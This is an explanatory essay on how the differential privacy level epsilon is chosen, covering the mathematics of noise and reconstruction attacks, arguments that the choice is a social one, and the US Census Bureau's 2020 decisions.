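# Choosing a differential privacy level as a social choice

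## What does a privacy level measure, and what changes when it is raised or lowered?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics, or training a model, from data about people. It limits how much any one person's data can change the output. The privacy level, a number written ε (epsilon), sets that limit. A smaller ε means stronger protection and, for a given method, less accurate results. The standard dates from 2006, and by 2018 its users included Google, Apple, Uber and the United States Census Bureau, according to *Differential Privacy*, a primer for readers without technical training (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018).

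A smaller ε gives more protection to the people in the data (the data subjects) but makes the results less accurate for the people who rely on them (the data users). The agency or company that holds the data and publishes the results (the data custodian) has to choose ε. The mathematics determines how much accuracy is lost at each value, but not which value to choose.

### Why accurate counts can expose people

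Suppose a health register publishes a monthly count of people in a town who have diabetes. The count is 523 in March and 522 in April, and a neighbour knows that the only change in between was that one resident, Jessie, moved away. The neighbour subtracts and learns that Jessie has diabetes. Neither count names anyone, and a rule against publishing small counts would allow both.

Publishing many counts reveals more than publishing one. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that enough statistics, even slightly wrong ones, allow an attacker to rebuild most of a confidential file. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument for a file of n people, each with one secret yes-or-no fact, where the attacker already knows everything else. The custodian answers every possible question of the form "how many people in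 this group are a yes?", with an error of up to 5% of n each time. The attacker picks any assignment of yeses and noes whose counts are all within 5% of n of the published answers. That assignment is right for at least 80% of the people. If it were wrong for more than 20%, it would be wrong in the same direction (a "no" for a true "yes", say) for more than 10%. The true count and the attacker's count for exactly that group would then differ by more than 10% of n, which is impossible because both are within 5% of n of the same published answer.

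This attack needs 2ⁿ answers, too many for any real file. Dinur and Nissim's second attack runs quickly and needs a number of random counts roughly proportional to n, but it works only if the errors stay well below √n. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so an attacker could still recover most of the secrets if the errors were around ten people.

Several different files, sometimes a great many, can fit the same published statistics, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses, so the theorem does not make every file recoverable. But an attacker does not have to be right about everyone. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues rebuilt full records from aggregate figures and reliably ranked them by how likely they were to appear in the real data. An attacker could use such a ranking to decide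 which records to pursue first.

Protection has to hold for each person separately, so preventing reconstruction is not enough either. Cohen and colleagues imagine a custodian who discards a random half of the file and publishes statistics from the rest. No attacker can recover three quarters of the secrets, because half of them are gone, but the statistics may reveal everything about the people whose records were kept.

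### The definition, and two things that come with ε

In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), most of them at the Census Bureau, consider a count that is 523 with one woman's record and 522 without it. They see no general agreement on how to determine what 523 reveals about her, because the answer depends on what the attacker already knows. Differential privacy avoids the question by making the output random. The custodian publishes the count plus a random amount, so 523, 522 or 519 could come out whether or not her record is in the file. One then compares how likely each figure is with her record and without it.

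The definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the founding paper of 2006. Let M be a randomised computation, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here e is about 2.718, and the bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal and the data have no effect on the output. At ε = 0.1 they may differ by a factor of up to about 1.1, at ε = 1 by up to about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by up to about 22,000. The guarantee applies to the computation, not its result, so nobody can tell from a published "523" whether it is private.

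A looser version has a second number, δ (delta), which Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006) added to the right-hand side of the formula in *Our Data, Ourselves*. This allows noise from the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, which breaks the pure ε bound on rare draws. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* describes δ as the maximum probability of infinite privacy loss. The actual probability can be lower. With Gaussian noise, for example, the loss occasionally exceeds ε but is never infinite. Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misinterpret δ, and that a computation satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, though many articles consider only one.

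A δ near 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, guarantees very little privacy, so δ has to be much smaller than that. The founding paper gives the example of a custodian who picks one of the n people at random and publishes that person's full record. In the later notation, this satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes somebody's record every time.

Protecting "one person's data" also requires choosing a unit of privacy. The *unit of privacy* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as the choice of which datasets count as neighbours, that is, as D and D′. De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, lists individuals, households and records as possible units, while NIST's *event-level privacy* covers a single transaction or row. If a bank publishes payment statistics at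 ε = 1 per transaction, the bound for a customer with 100 transactions weakens to ε = 100 for her whole history, because replacing that history takes 100 one-transaction changes and each multiplies the permitted ratio by e. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a textbook chapter, rates the choice of unit at least as important as the choice of ε.

Definitions also vary, in a smaller way, in how neighbouring datasets differ. Under NIST's *bounded differential privacy*, one person's data change but the number of people stays the same, so the custodian may publish the dataset's exact size. If neighbours differ by the presence or absence of one person, the custodian must add noise to the size too.

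### Noise on a count

The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The custodian adds to the true count a random number v with probability density (ε/2)·e^(−ε|v|), which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. When one person's data change, the true count changes by at most one and the density curve for the published count shifts by the same amount. The density at any point therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which satisfies the definition.

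The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, which is about 14 people at ε = 0.1, 1.4 at ε = 1 and 0.14 at ε = 10. At ε = 0.1, the diabetes register might publish 531 in March and 509 in April, and the neighbour would learn almost nothing by subtracting one from the other. At ε = 10, rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number recovers the true count more than 99% of the time, so the neighbour can subtract as before.

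At a given privacy level, the noise grows in proportion to how far one person can shift the result, which Dwork and colleagues call the sensitivity of the statistic. The sensitivity of a count is one, while that of a sum of incomes is as large as the largest income the custodian allows for. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so it matters more when the count is small. An error of 14 people is under 3% of 523 and negligible in a city of a million, but more than a third of a hamlet of 40.

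### What an attacker can learn

Bayes' rule makes ε easier to interpret. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person's odds after seeing a publication equal their odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the publication is if the claim is true than if it is false. The explainer *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* describes differential privacy as a cap of e^ε on that ratio.

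An attacker who thinks Jessie has a 1% chance of having diabetes puts the odds at 1 to 99. At ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a chance of about 2.7%. At ε = 5, they can rise as high as 148 to 99, a chance of 60%.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise on one count | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 people | 1.1% | 52% |
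| 1 | 1.4 people | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.28 people | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.14 people | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

These are worst cases, which assume an attacker who already knows everyone else's record. If a single count is published with Laplace noise, such an attacker can reach the ceiling. Suppose the others account for 522 cases. Any published figure of 523 or more then raises the odds that Jessie is a case by the full factor of e^ε. An attacker who is unsure about a few dozen other residents learns much less, because that uncertainty acts like extra noise. When many noisy figures are published, their errors seldom all favour the same guess, so the attacker usually stays below the ceiling. Kifer and colleagues accept that pure ε-differential privacy may overestimate the risk in certain cases, even against extremely powerful attackers.

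The cap also applies only to what Jessie's own record adds, which is the difference between what an attacker concludes with her record in the file and what the same attacker would conclude without it. If the register shows that half the town has diabetes, a stranger's belief that she has it may jump from 1% to 50%, but it would have jumped just as far if her record had been left out. Kifer and colleagues illustrate this with the first large study to tie smoking to lung cancer. An insurer can use the study's results against a smoker born after it ended, and that smoker is worse off, but not because of a breach of confidentiality.

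*Differential Privacy* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) explains the bound as a limit on the added risk of harm. Taking part in a study multiplies the chance of any bad event that could follow from its published results by at most e^ε, compared with staying out. A participant's insurance premium may still go up, but at ε = 0.1 her taking part makes that at most about a tenth more likely. Because the bound is multiplicative, it is most reassuring for events that were already very unlikely.

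A privacy level also limits how reliably an attacker can tell whether a person is in the data. De Fondeville's formula for these membership attacks implies that an attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can detect a true member at most 14% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 5, the limit rises above 99%.

### Composition and the privacy budget

A custodian rarely publishes only one number. If the register answered the same question 100 times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation from 1.4 people to 0.14. Composition rules limit the total privacy loss from repeated releases. Two releases at ε can each change the odds by a factor of up to e^ε, so together they can change them by up to e^(2ε). In general, T releases together satisfy the definition at Tε and, as Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues proved, at Tδ, even if each question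 depends on the earlier answers. Simple addition gives a safe upper bound, and finer accounting methods often give a lower total. Rounding, combining or otherwise processing the published figures alone does not raise the total.

This is why custodians talk about a privacy budget, which is a total ε for everything they publish from one dataset. They have to choose how large the total should be and how to divide it.

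Suppose the total is ε = 1 and the register wants to publish ten overlapping counts. Dividing the total equally gives each count ε = 0.1 and noise of 14 people. If one count matters most and receives half the total, its noise falls to under 3 people, while the noise on each of the other nine rises to about 25. The total is still 1, but people who use those nine counts get less accurate figures. Counts of groups that do not overlap use much less of the total. Changing one resident's age moves one person from one age group to another, so the noise needed for each group is the same whether the table has five groups or a hundred.

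How the total ε is divided among tables also affects protection. If age enters only one table, and that table has ε = 0.1, an attacker trying to learn Jessie's age is limited by the bound for 0.1, even if the total is 1. Kifer and colleagues work out these more specific guarantees for the 2020 census, and say it is a mistake to believe that a single number must sum up the protection.

### The privacy–accuracy frontier

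The privacy–accuracy frontier shows the best accuracy that known methods can reach at each ε. When ε is 0, the output cannot depend on the data, so it is useless. It is also useless when ε is far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the file. Changing one person's data at a time turns any file into any other in n steps, and at such a small ε, even two entirely different files produce each output with nearly the same probability. Dwork and colleagues conclude that some leakage is inherent in any useful statistic.

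As ε rises, accuracy improves quickly at first and then slowly. For a single count, raising ε from 0.1 to 1 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by almost 13 people, and raising it from 1 to 10 reduces it by little more than one. The most an attacker's odds can grow rises from a factor of 1.1 to 2.7 in the first step, and from 2.7 to about 22,000 in the second.

The shape of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy depends on the data and how they are used. In a survey of 10,000 people, half of them smokers, random sampling gives the number of smokers a standard deviation of 50, and adding Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 raises it only to 52. A full census of a hamlet of 40 has no sampling error, but the same noise makes the count too inaccurate to be useful. Cohen and colleagues note that, for some sets of statistics, differentially private methods can match the accuracy limit implied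 by reconstruction attacks, so a slight reduction in accuracy can replace a blatant privacy violation with strong protection.

A custodian using an inefficient method is below the frontier and can improve accuracy without weakening anyone's privacy. Research can also raise the frontier. Before 2006, the known methods for tables with many categories needed noise in proportion to the number of categories, and the founding paper showed that a constant amount is enough. On the frontier, though, making the same publication more accurate requires a weaker privacy bound for the people in the data. Dwork and colleagues described ε from the outset as "a parameter chosen by policy".

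## Why has the choice been called a social question and not a technical one?

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues left the choice of ε to policy, in contrast to sensitivity, which is inherent in the statistic and "not chosen by policy". Two years later, in *Differential Privacy: A Survey of Results*, Dwork, of Microsoft Research, wrote that the choice of ε is "essentially a social question" and beyond the scope of her paper. Later authors quote this phrase.

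She tended to think of ε as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 and 1.1), and her reasoning shows why she thought the question was social. An ε of ln 2 allows the probability of a bad event to double. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing their insurance might accept 2 in 10,000. Someone who already faces a 20% chance and finds it barely tolerable would reject 40%, and might accept only ε = 0.01, which allows an increase to 20.2%. The right value depends on which harms people fear and how close to unacceptable the risk already is.

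Dwork also assumed that society had already judged a database's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. Her guarantee limits the extra risk a person takes by joining the database, so choosing ε cannot settle whether the database should exist.

In 2012 the computer scientist Omer Reingold took up the theme in a blog post, *Occupy Database – Privacy is a Social Choice*. He was responding to a complaint from Paul Ohm, a law professor at the University of Colorado. As Reingold remembered it, Ohm had noticed that whenever privacy concerns come up in law and policy forums, someone invokes differential privacy, sometimes to shut the discussion down. Reingold replied that no mathematical notion can replace social debate.

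Reingold's post is mostly about the definition of privacy and hardly about ε. He imagined a regulator, Carol, who must decide what Alice may remove from a database before anyone studies it. If Alice may remove her own record and perhaps a few others, ordinary differential privacy is the right definition. In a social network's data, she may also want to remove her messages and pictures from her friends' records, which requires a different definition of neighbouring datasets. And if a pollutant has raised health risks across Alice's village, a study that detects this will reveal something about her whether or not her record is included. Reingold thought this might be an acceptable sacrifice, but Carol cannot derive that from the mathematics.

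Readers raised ε in the comments, and one compared the problem to asking what a person's time is worth. That question is also hard to answer in the abstract, although people exchange hours for money every day. On this view, ε is a currency people can use to trade privacy for useful results.

### No preferred point on the frontier

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treat the privacy–accuracy frontier as economists treat a factory's production possibilities. Its slope is the rate at which a statistical agency can trade privacy for accuracy. They measure inaccuracy by expected squared error, which is 2/ε² for a single count with Laplace noise. The slope is then 4/ε³, so a small increase in ε reduces the squared error a million times faster at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 10. Whether to give up accuracy for more privacy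 depends on how much people value each, and Abowd and Schmutte find no help with that in formal privacy models.

The point where the curve of noise against ε seems to level off depends on how the graph is drawn, so it is a poor basis for choosing ε. The standard deviation of the noise falls tenfold between ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, and tenfold again between ε = 1 and ε = 10, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

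The law does not set a privacy level either. As Abowd and Schmutte point out, the Census Bureau must publish population data for redrawing legislative districts and must not publish anything from which an individual's data can be identified, but the law gives no number for either duty.

Some numerical settings are matters for experts. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) compares ε with the settings that determine how much computing an attacker needs to break a cipher. Experts can test those settings. Rainbow, a candidate in the US competition for codes that resist quantum computers, was eliminated after a researcher showed that a laptop could break its proposed version in a weekend. A cautious setting can also be good enough for everybody, which is why Judson and Feigenbaum call that choice empirical and not social. They see no comparable test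 for ε. An attack can show that a particular ε allows a particular disclosure, but people can still disagree about whether the statistics were worth that disclosure.

### One level for everyone

The currency analogy works best when each person can negotiate her own terms, which she usually can't do with published statistics. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Accurate official statistics fit that description. Abowd and Schmutte argue that privacy protection does too, because the agency sets one ε and everyone gets the same guarantee. If two neighbours are in the same noisy count, one cannot have ε = 0.1 while the other has ε = 5. They cite Dwork's remark as an early hint of this.

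In earlier economic models, including that of Hsu and colleagues, an analyst pays individuals for the use of their data. Abowd and Schmutte object that this transaction leaves out everyone else who benefits from the published figures. It also covers only the privacy losses of people who choose to take part, whereas answering the census is compulsory.

A market can fail here. Suppose a further increase in accuracy is worth $5, $3 and $2 to three data users, and compensating the data subjects would cost $8. The increase is worthwhile because the users together value it at $10. But none of them will pay $8 alone, and each would like the others to pay for the improved figures.

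In *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods*, Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues (2019) model a firm that buys the right to use people's data at a given ε and sells a statistic computed from them. The firm buys just enough to satisfy the customer who values accuracy most, and everyone else uses the statistic free. The paper proves that the firm supplies less accuracy and more privacy than would maximise total welfare.

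The direction of that error depends on the model. Abowd and colleagues say that when both goods are public, one cannot tell in advance which of them a private supplier will get wrong. The firm in their model must pay data subjects for every unit of privacy loss. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a company that already holds the data and pays nobody will provide too much privacy. More generally, individual purchases need not add up to the level that suits everyone best. Abowd and Schmutte would have the agency calculate that level from total welfare, but one can accept the public-goods argument and still prefer a vote or a decision by the legislature.

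A reviewer inside the Census Bureau questioned whether one ε for everyone is the right measure, since the risk may be concentrated among a few people with unusual records. Abowd and Schmutte answered that in every database they know of, each record is unique. This is a good reason to give everyone a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't make the stakes equal. Disclosure of citizenship matters far more to a non-citizen than to a citizen. The uniform level is also partly a legal choice. Abowd and Schmutte base it on equal protection under the law, which they take to govern most national statistical agencies.

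### Technical decisions with winners and losers

Like ε itself, other parts of the design, such as the unit of privacy, are difficult to leave to specialists. A bank that protects single transactions can advertise the same ε to every customer, though the guarantee is much weaker for those who use their accounts most.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives further examples from machine learning. Apple advertised ε = 1 for its first system but allowed a budget of 16 per day, so the total soon exceeded any meaningful level. Label differential privacy protects only the label, which is the fact a model is trained to predict, such as a diagnosis, and treats the person's other characteristics as public. The reported ε is lower because it doesn't cover most of the person's data. Yet if the model predicts well, those characteristics reveal much about the diagnosis.

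Data users compete for shares of the privacy budget. In *Centering Policy and Practice*, Cummings and Sarathy (2024) describe dividing it as zero-sum, because more accuracy for one group's statistics can mean less for another's. They cite the 2020 census, for which the Census Bureau had to consider how much of the budget to give to figures on tribal communities. Openness about the trade-off made it harder to engage meaningfully with the people affected, since everyone could see that they were competing for a fixed total.

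Publishing some figures exactly goes further, because perfect accuracy corresponds to an infinite ε. Suppose the diabetes register publishes the town's total without noise because hospital funding depends on it, and adds noise to everything else. The hospital gets the right amount of money, but Jessie's neighbour can once again subtract one month's total from the next. The custodian has put the funding formula ahead of Jessie's privacy, though in the documentation this may look like a minor exemption for one table.

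Even choosing a better method, which seems the step most likely to be purely technical, depends on policy choices. Abowd and Schmutte use the matrix mechanism, which adds noise to a well-chosen set of counts and computes the requested statistics from those. It can reduce the total error at the same ε, but that total depends on which statistics the custodian includes and how it weighs their errors. Abowd and Schmutte cite a proof by Hai Brenner and Kobbi Nissim that, for anything beyond a single count, no method is best for all users and uses. Experts can find the least noisy method only after someone has chosen the list of statistics, the measure of error and ε. The dispute over the Commerce Department's June 2026 order also concerns where policy ends and method begins.

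### Whether other methods avoid the problem

Critics sometimes cite the difficulty of setting ε as a reason to use something other than differential privacy. Cyffers replies that the difficulty comes from privacy itself, and that anyone who assesses the risk rigorously will face it.

Cyffers argues partly that people have poor intuition about privacy. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census, although none of the three looks like an identifier. What people regard as a violation also depends on who receives the information and on what terms, and no single metric can capture all of that. Cyffers thinks methods without an ε may seem simpler because their users haven't worked out the risk. One such method, k-anonymity, makes each record look the same as several others, but applying it twice to the same data can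 make a person uniquely identifiable.

She also doesn't expect the public to judge ε directly. Few people could say how accurate a medical classifier needs to be, but experts work that out, and people still use accuracy as a measure. She wants people to consider the order of magnitude of ε and look more closely at what the guarantee covers.

The same ε can have very different effects depending on the number of possible answers. In randomised response, each person's device sometimes replaces the true answer with a random one. With two possible answers, ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) means the device reports the truth 75% of the time. If the question is which of 3,790 emoji a person used, the device reports the truth only 0.08% of the time at the same ε, and reaching 75% takes an ε of about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that a large ε can still offer real protection when there are many possible outputs.

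In the example, an attacker with no prior information ends up 75% sure in both cases, but starts from 50% in one and from 1 in 3,790 in the other. Whether the two cases offer equal protection is a question of values, because it depends on whether one cares about the attacker's final certainty or about how much the attacker learned. Cummings and Sarathy report a similar disagreement in practice. Differential privacy limits the risk that a person's own record adds, while many of the people affected care about the total risk.

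Cyffers rightly argues that switching methods doesn't avoid the choice. An agency that swaps records between households still has to decide how many to swap, and so still trades accuracy for protection. Her argument doesn't show who should make that decision, or how much risk is acceptable for what benefit. The comparison with accuracy helps less with these questions, because experts can say how accurate a classifier must be once somebody has decided what it is for and how serious its mistakes are. With ε, people disagree about those very points, and the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit.

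Orders of magnitude are also too coarse for some decisions, because an attacker can learn far more at ε = 5 than at ε = 1. De Fondeville says the appropriate ε depends on the law, the sensitivity of the data and who will see the results. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) report in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that there is still no standard way to set ε.

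### How formal language can hide the choice

Ohm worried that people would use differential privacy to end an argument. Judson and Feigenbaum explain how this can happen even when nobody intends it. People readily understand that somebody designed an algorithm and could have designed it differently, but a parameter looks more like a detail of a formula, which must be either right or wrong. Judson and Feigenbaum call this hazard the "pretense of formalism". It may lead lawyers and officials to leave the choice of ε to whoever builds the system, though that person has no special authority to decide how much risk others should bear.

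Judson and Feigenbaum's main example is a court filing in which the Census Bureau defended its method for the 2020 census. The Bureau described differential privacy as "mathematically grounded" in a way that lets statisticians understand the limits of what they can publish and what privacy they can offer. Judson and Feigenbaum accept this but object that it leaves out the social choice of where those limits should be.

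The term "differentially private" means little unless the value of ε is given. Judson and Feigenbaum calculate that a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time satisfy the bound at ε = 1.61, although anyone could tell them apart after a few dozen tosses. The Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61, which on its own allows the odds to change by a factor of more than 300 million in the worst case.

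A political choice can take a numerical form that people find easy to discuss. Judson and Feigenbaum contrast ε with a rule for search engines that sets the minimum and maximum number of top results with a given characteristic. Neither ε nor these limits have a mathematical basis, but a legislator can understand the limits and object to them, which few people can do with ε.

Still, a published number gives critics something to challenge. The Census Bureau could not reveal how it had added noise under its earlier method, swapping, and Cummings and Sarathy think this encouraged people to treat the figures as fact. Once the Bureau had published its ε, many critics attacked the amount of accuracy it had given up. Bailie (2026), who wrote *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations* while at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, thinks publishing ε could strengthen public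 trust or frighten some groups by showing them how exposed they are.

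## How have privacy levels been chosen in practice?

When the Census Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census, it also said that policy makers, not technologists, would set ε. In *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy*, Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek (2018) asked how policy makers should choose it and found very little guidance in the literature. Garfinkel and Abowd both worked at the Bureau, and its responsible committee had by then set ε for one data product.

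For that product, a specialist prepared graphs showing how accuracy rose with ε. The committee picked a value that gave enough accuracy, then tripled it so that the researchers could make several more releases from the same data without requesting more privacy budget. The final ε was far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had in mind. Garfinkel and colleagues read the inventors' early writings as implying values "much less than one".

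Tripling ε allows three releases at the first value, but it cubes the cap on the factor by which an attacker's odds can change. If the committee's first value had been 2, the cap would have risen from about 7 to about 400. The committee could use the graphs to justify its first value, but not the other two thirds of the budget, because nobody could yet say what the extra releases would contain or who would need them.

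### The first trials for the 2020 census

The same body, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP), set the privacy level for the 2020 census. The committee's members are all senior career executives, according to *New DAS Phase*, a Census Bureau newsletter for data users.

Before the 2020 census, DSEP approved a public trial of the new system. The trial, approved in August 2019, used the 2010 census records so that users could compare the results with figures they already had. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) gives the committee's goal as the lowest ε that would support "the legitimate needs of our users". After looking at illustrations of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy at several values, DSEP chose ε = 6 for the trial, split into 4 for data on people and 2 for data on housing. According to the memorandum, the same ε would not give the same accuracy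 in the real census, because the algorithm would improve and many more publications would draw on the privacy budget. Users also could not measure the new errors exactly, because the published 2010 figures already contained undisclosed changes from swapping.

The system, called the TopDown Algorithm, takes noisy counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, then adjusts them so that they add up and are all non-negative whole numbers. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), a paper by Bureau staff, describes the errors this adjustment adds. If nobody on a block belongs to some category, the noisy count may be −2 or +2, but the adjusted count cannot be negative. The adjusted counts for empty categories are therefore too high on average, and because state totals are fixed, the counts for other categories must be too low.

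These adjustment errors dominated the first trial. The Census Bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) lists the average errors in population counts for all five trials:

| Trial data | Total ε | Error in counties under 1,000 people | Error in urban blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 6 | 28.49% | 9.21 people |
| May 2020 | 6 | 2.72% | 7.70 people |
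| September 2020 | 4.5 | 3.37% | 3.78 people |
| November 2020 | 4.5 | 6.38% | 3.93 people |
| April 2021 | 12.2 | 0.72% | 2.52 people |

The Bureau's newsletters give 4.5 for all four early trials, but the memorandum and the TopDown paper give 6 for the first two.

The Census Bureau kept ε roughly constant through its trials so that users could see the effect of the algorithm alone. Between October 2019 and May 2020, the error in the smallest counties fell by 90% at the same ε. The first version of the algorithm was far below the privacy–accuracy frontier, so a committee that judged ε = 6 by its results would have blamed the privacy level for the algorithm's faults. After the November trial, many users still found the errors unacceptable for some of their tables. The Bureau replied that the fixed privacy budget was now the cause, and that it would use a higher one in future trials.

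### An accuracy target for redistricting

The Bureau then fixed the accuracy it wanted and searched for an ε that would achieve it. The first file due for release was the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts and the Justice Department uses to enforce the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Bureau based its accuracy target on sample cases from the department and comments from other users. According to the Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements*, in any area with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within 5 percentage points of the enumerated share at least 95% of the time. If the census counts 260 Hispanic residents in a town of 500, or 52%, a published share from 47% to 57% would be within that margin.

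The Census Bureau based the target on the largest group because of what the Justice Department and other users told it about voting rights cases. The Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* (2021) explains that these cases depend on whether a large and compact minority could form a district and elect representatives of its choice. The districts did not exist yet, so the staff used block groups, towns and similar areas as stand-ins.

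The Census Bureau tuned the system on the 2010 records, in more than 600 test runs, because settings tuned on the 2020 records would have leaked information about the people in them. For each geographic level, it looked for the smallest privacy-loss budget that met the accuracy target when every other level had an unlimited budget. It then combined the levels, starting with the nation and the states. It set these two at the values it had found, raised both in proportion until the target was met again, added the counties, and continued down to the blocks.

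The search ended at a total ε of 12.2 (10.3 for people and 1.9 for housing), which DSEP chose for the April 2021 trial. Among towns and similar areas with 500 to 549 people, 99.52% met the target. The Bureau also published a version at 4.5, so users could see how much accuracy the higher ε added.

The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) compared the noise added for privacy with the mistakes that any census makes, such as missing people or counting them twice. In 2010 those mistakes left the average county total uncertain by about 960 people, while the noise added an average error of 5. For single blocks, the mistakes left an uncertainty of about 6 people and the noise added an error of about 3, so the comparison is a strong defence of the county totals but a weaker one of the block counts.

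### From 12.2 to 19.61

Users had until 28 May 2021 to comment on the April data. The Bureau asked whether the data would be good enough for their work, if not, how much more accuracy they would need, and whether the planned tables raised any confidentiality concerns. On 8 June DSEP chose the final settings for the redistricting file. The next day the Census Bureau (2021) announced the total of ε = 19.61, made up of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing.

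The announcement lists five groups of comments, all of them requests for better accuracy or less bias. Figures for tribal areas had become less accurate in April. Errors differed between large and small places, and between racially mixed and more uniform ones. Users also wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, on towns and tracts, and on how many homes were occupied. The Bureau met some of these requests by changing the algorithm and others by increasing the privacy budget. It refused a request for nearly perfect block counts, which it said would make a working disclosure avoidance system impossible.

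In the announcement, the Census Bureau called the new ε "exponentially higher" than the old one. Raising ε from 12.2 to 19.61 multiplies the cap on an attacker's odds by about 1,650. In exchange, the published population of a city of 2,500 is between five people too low and six too high 90% of the time, according to the bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022).

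The redistricting target explains a privacy-loss budget of 12.2, but not the rest of the increase. The April data already met the target in areas of 500 people, and the final settings met it in towns with as few as 200 to 249 people. The additional budget mainly served other uses, such as population estimates. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021) pairs the groups of comments with charts of the errors that the new settings reduced.

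In 2019, DSEP set out to find the lowest ε that met users' legitimate needs, a value that rises whenever the list of needs gets longer. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) describes the committee as controlling both the total privacy budget and how it was divided, so that particular tables met their accuracy targets. The committee also promised to consider how each budget would affect respondents' protection. But the announcements of its decisions contain numerical targets only for accuracy, so respondents had no test comparable to the one users could apply to show that a table had failed.

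### How the Bureau divided the total

From September 2020 the system used Gaussian noise, and the staff kept their accounts in ρ (rho), the privacy measure of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Values of ρ for separate releases add up, and one can convert a total into ε after choosing a δ. The Bureau chose δ = 10⁻¹⁰, about a thirtieth of one divided by the US population. The final total was ρ = 2.63, of which the data on people received 2.56. The TopDown paper gives the fractions from which one can work out the amount for each geographic level:

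| Level | ρ for data on people, April 2021 | ρ for data on people, final settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| States | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Counties | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tracts | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block groups | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Blocks | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.05 | 2.56 |

The total more than doubled, but the amount for blocks fell to a fifth of its previous level. The block-level budget largely determines how well the system hides where a person lives within a small area. Jessie was therefore better protected in June than in April against an attacker who knew her block group and wanted to find her block, even though the headline ε had risen from 12.2 to 19.61. The Bureau could cut the block-level budget and still improve the figures for tracts and block groups because it had found a more efficient way to group the blocks.

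Although the Bureau publishes state populations exactly, it allotted a large amount of the budget to states, mostly for tribal areas. Where a state contains American Indian or Alaska Native areas, the algorithm splits the state into those areas and the remainder, and has to estimate the population of each part. The share of the whole budget for people that went to these estimates rose from about 10% in April to about 32% in the final settings.

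The figure of 19.61 depends partly on how the Bureau converted ρ to ε. It converted the two values of ρ separately and added the results, to make comparison with the early trials easier. Adding the ρ values first and then converting is more accurate, and gives an ε of about 17.4. The noise and the data are the same, but the cap on an attacker's odds is about nine times lower with the second method.

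In other respects 19.61 is too low. It leaves out three kinds of figure that the Bureau published without noise: state populations, the number of housing units on each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student residences. It also covers only the redistricting file. In October 2022 DSEP approved more budget for the next file, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, which the Bureau expected to contain more than 7.5 billion statistics. By then the committee could do little to make the ages of people in group quarters more accurate, because the settings of the redistricting file limited what was possible.

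### What practitioners said, and the idea of a registry

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed 11 people from seven organisations who had built differentially private systems and asked how they had made their choices. The sample was small and covered early deployments. The interviewees did not agree on how to choose ε, or even on how to approach the question. Their choices varied widely, so their systems gave very different guarantees, and the organisations shared little information with one another.

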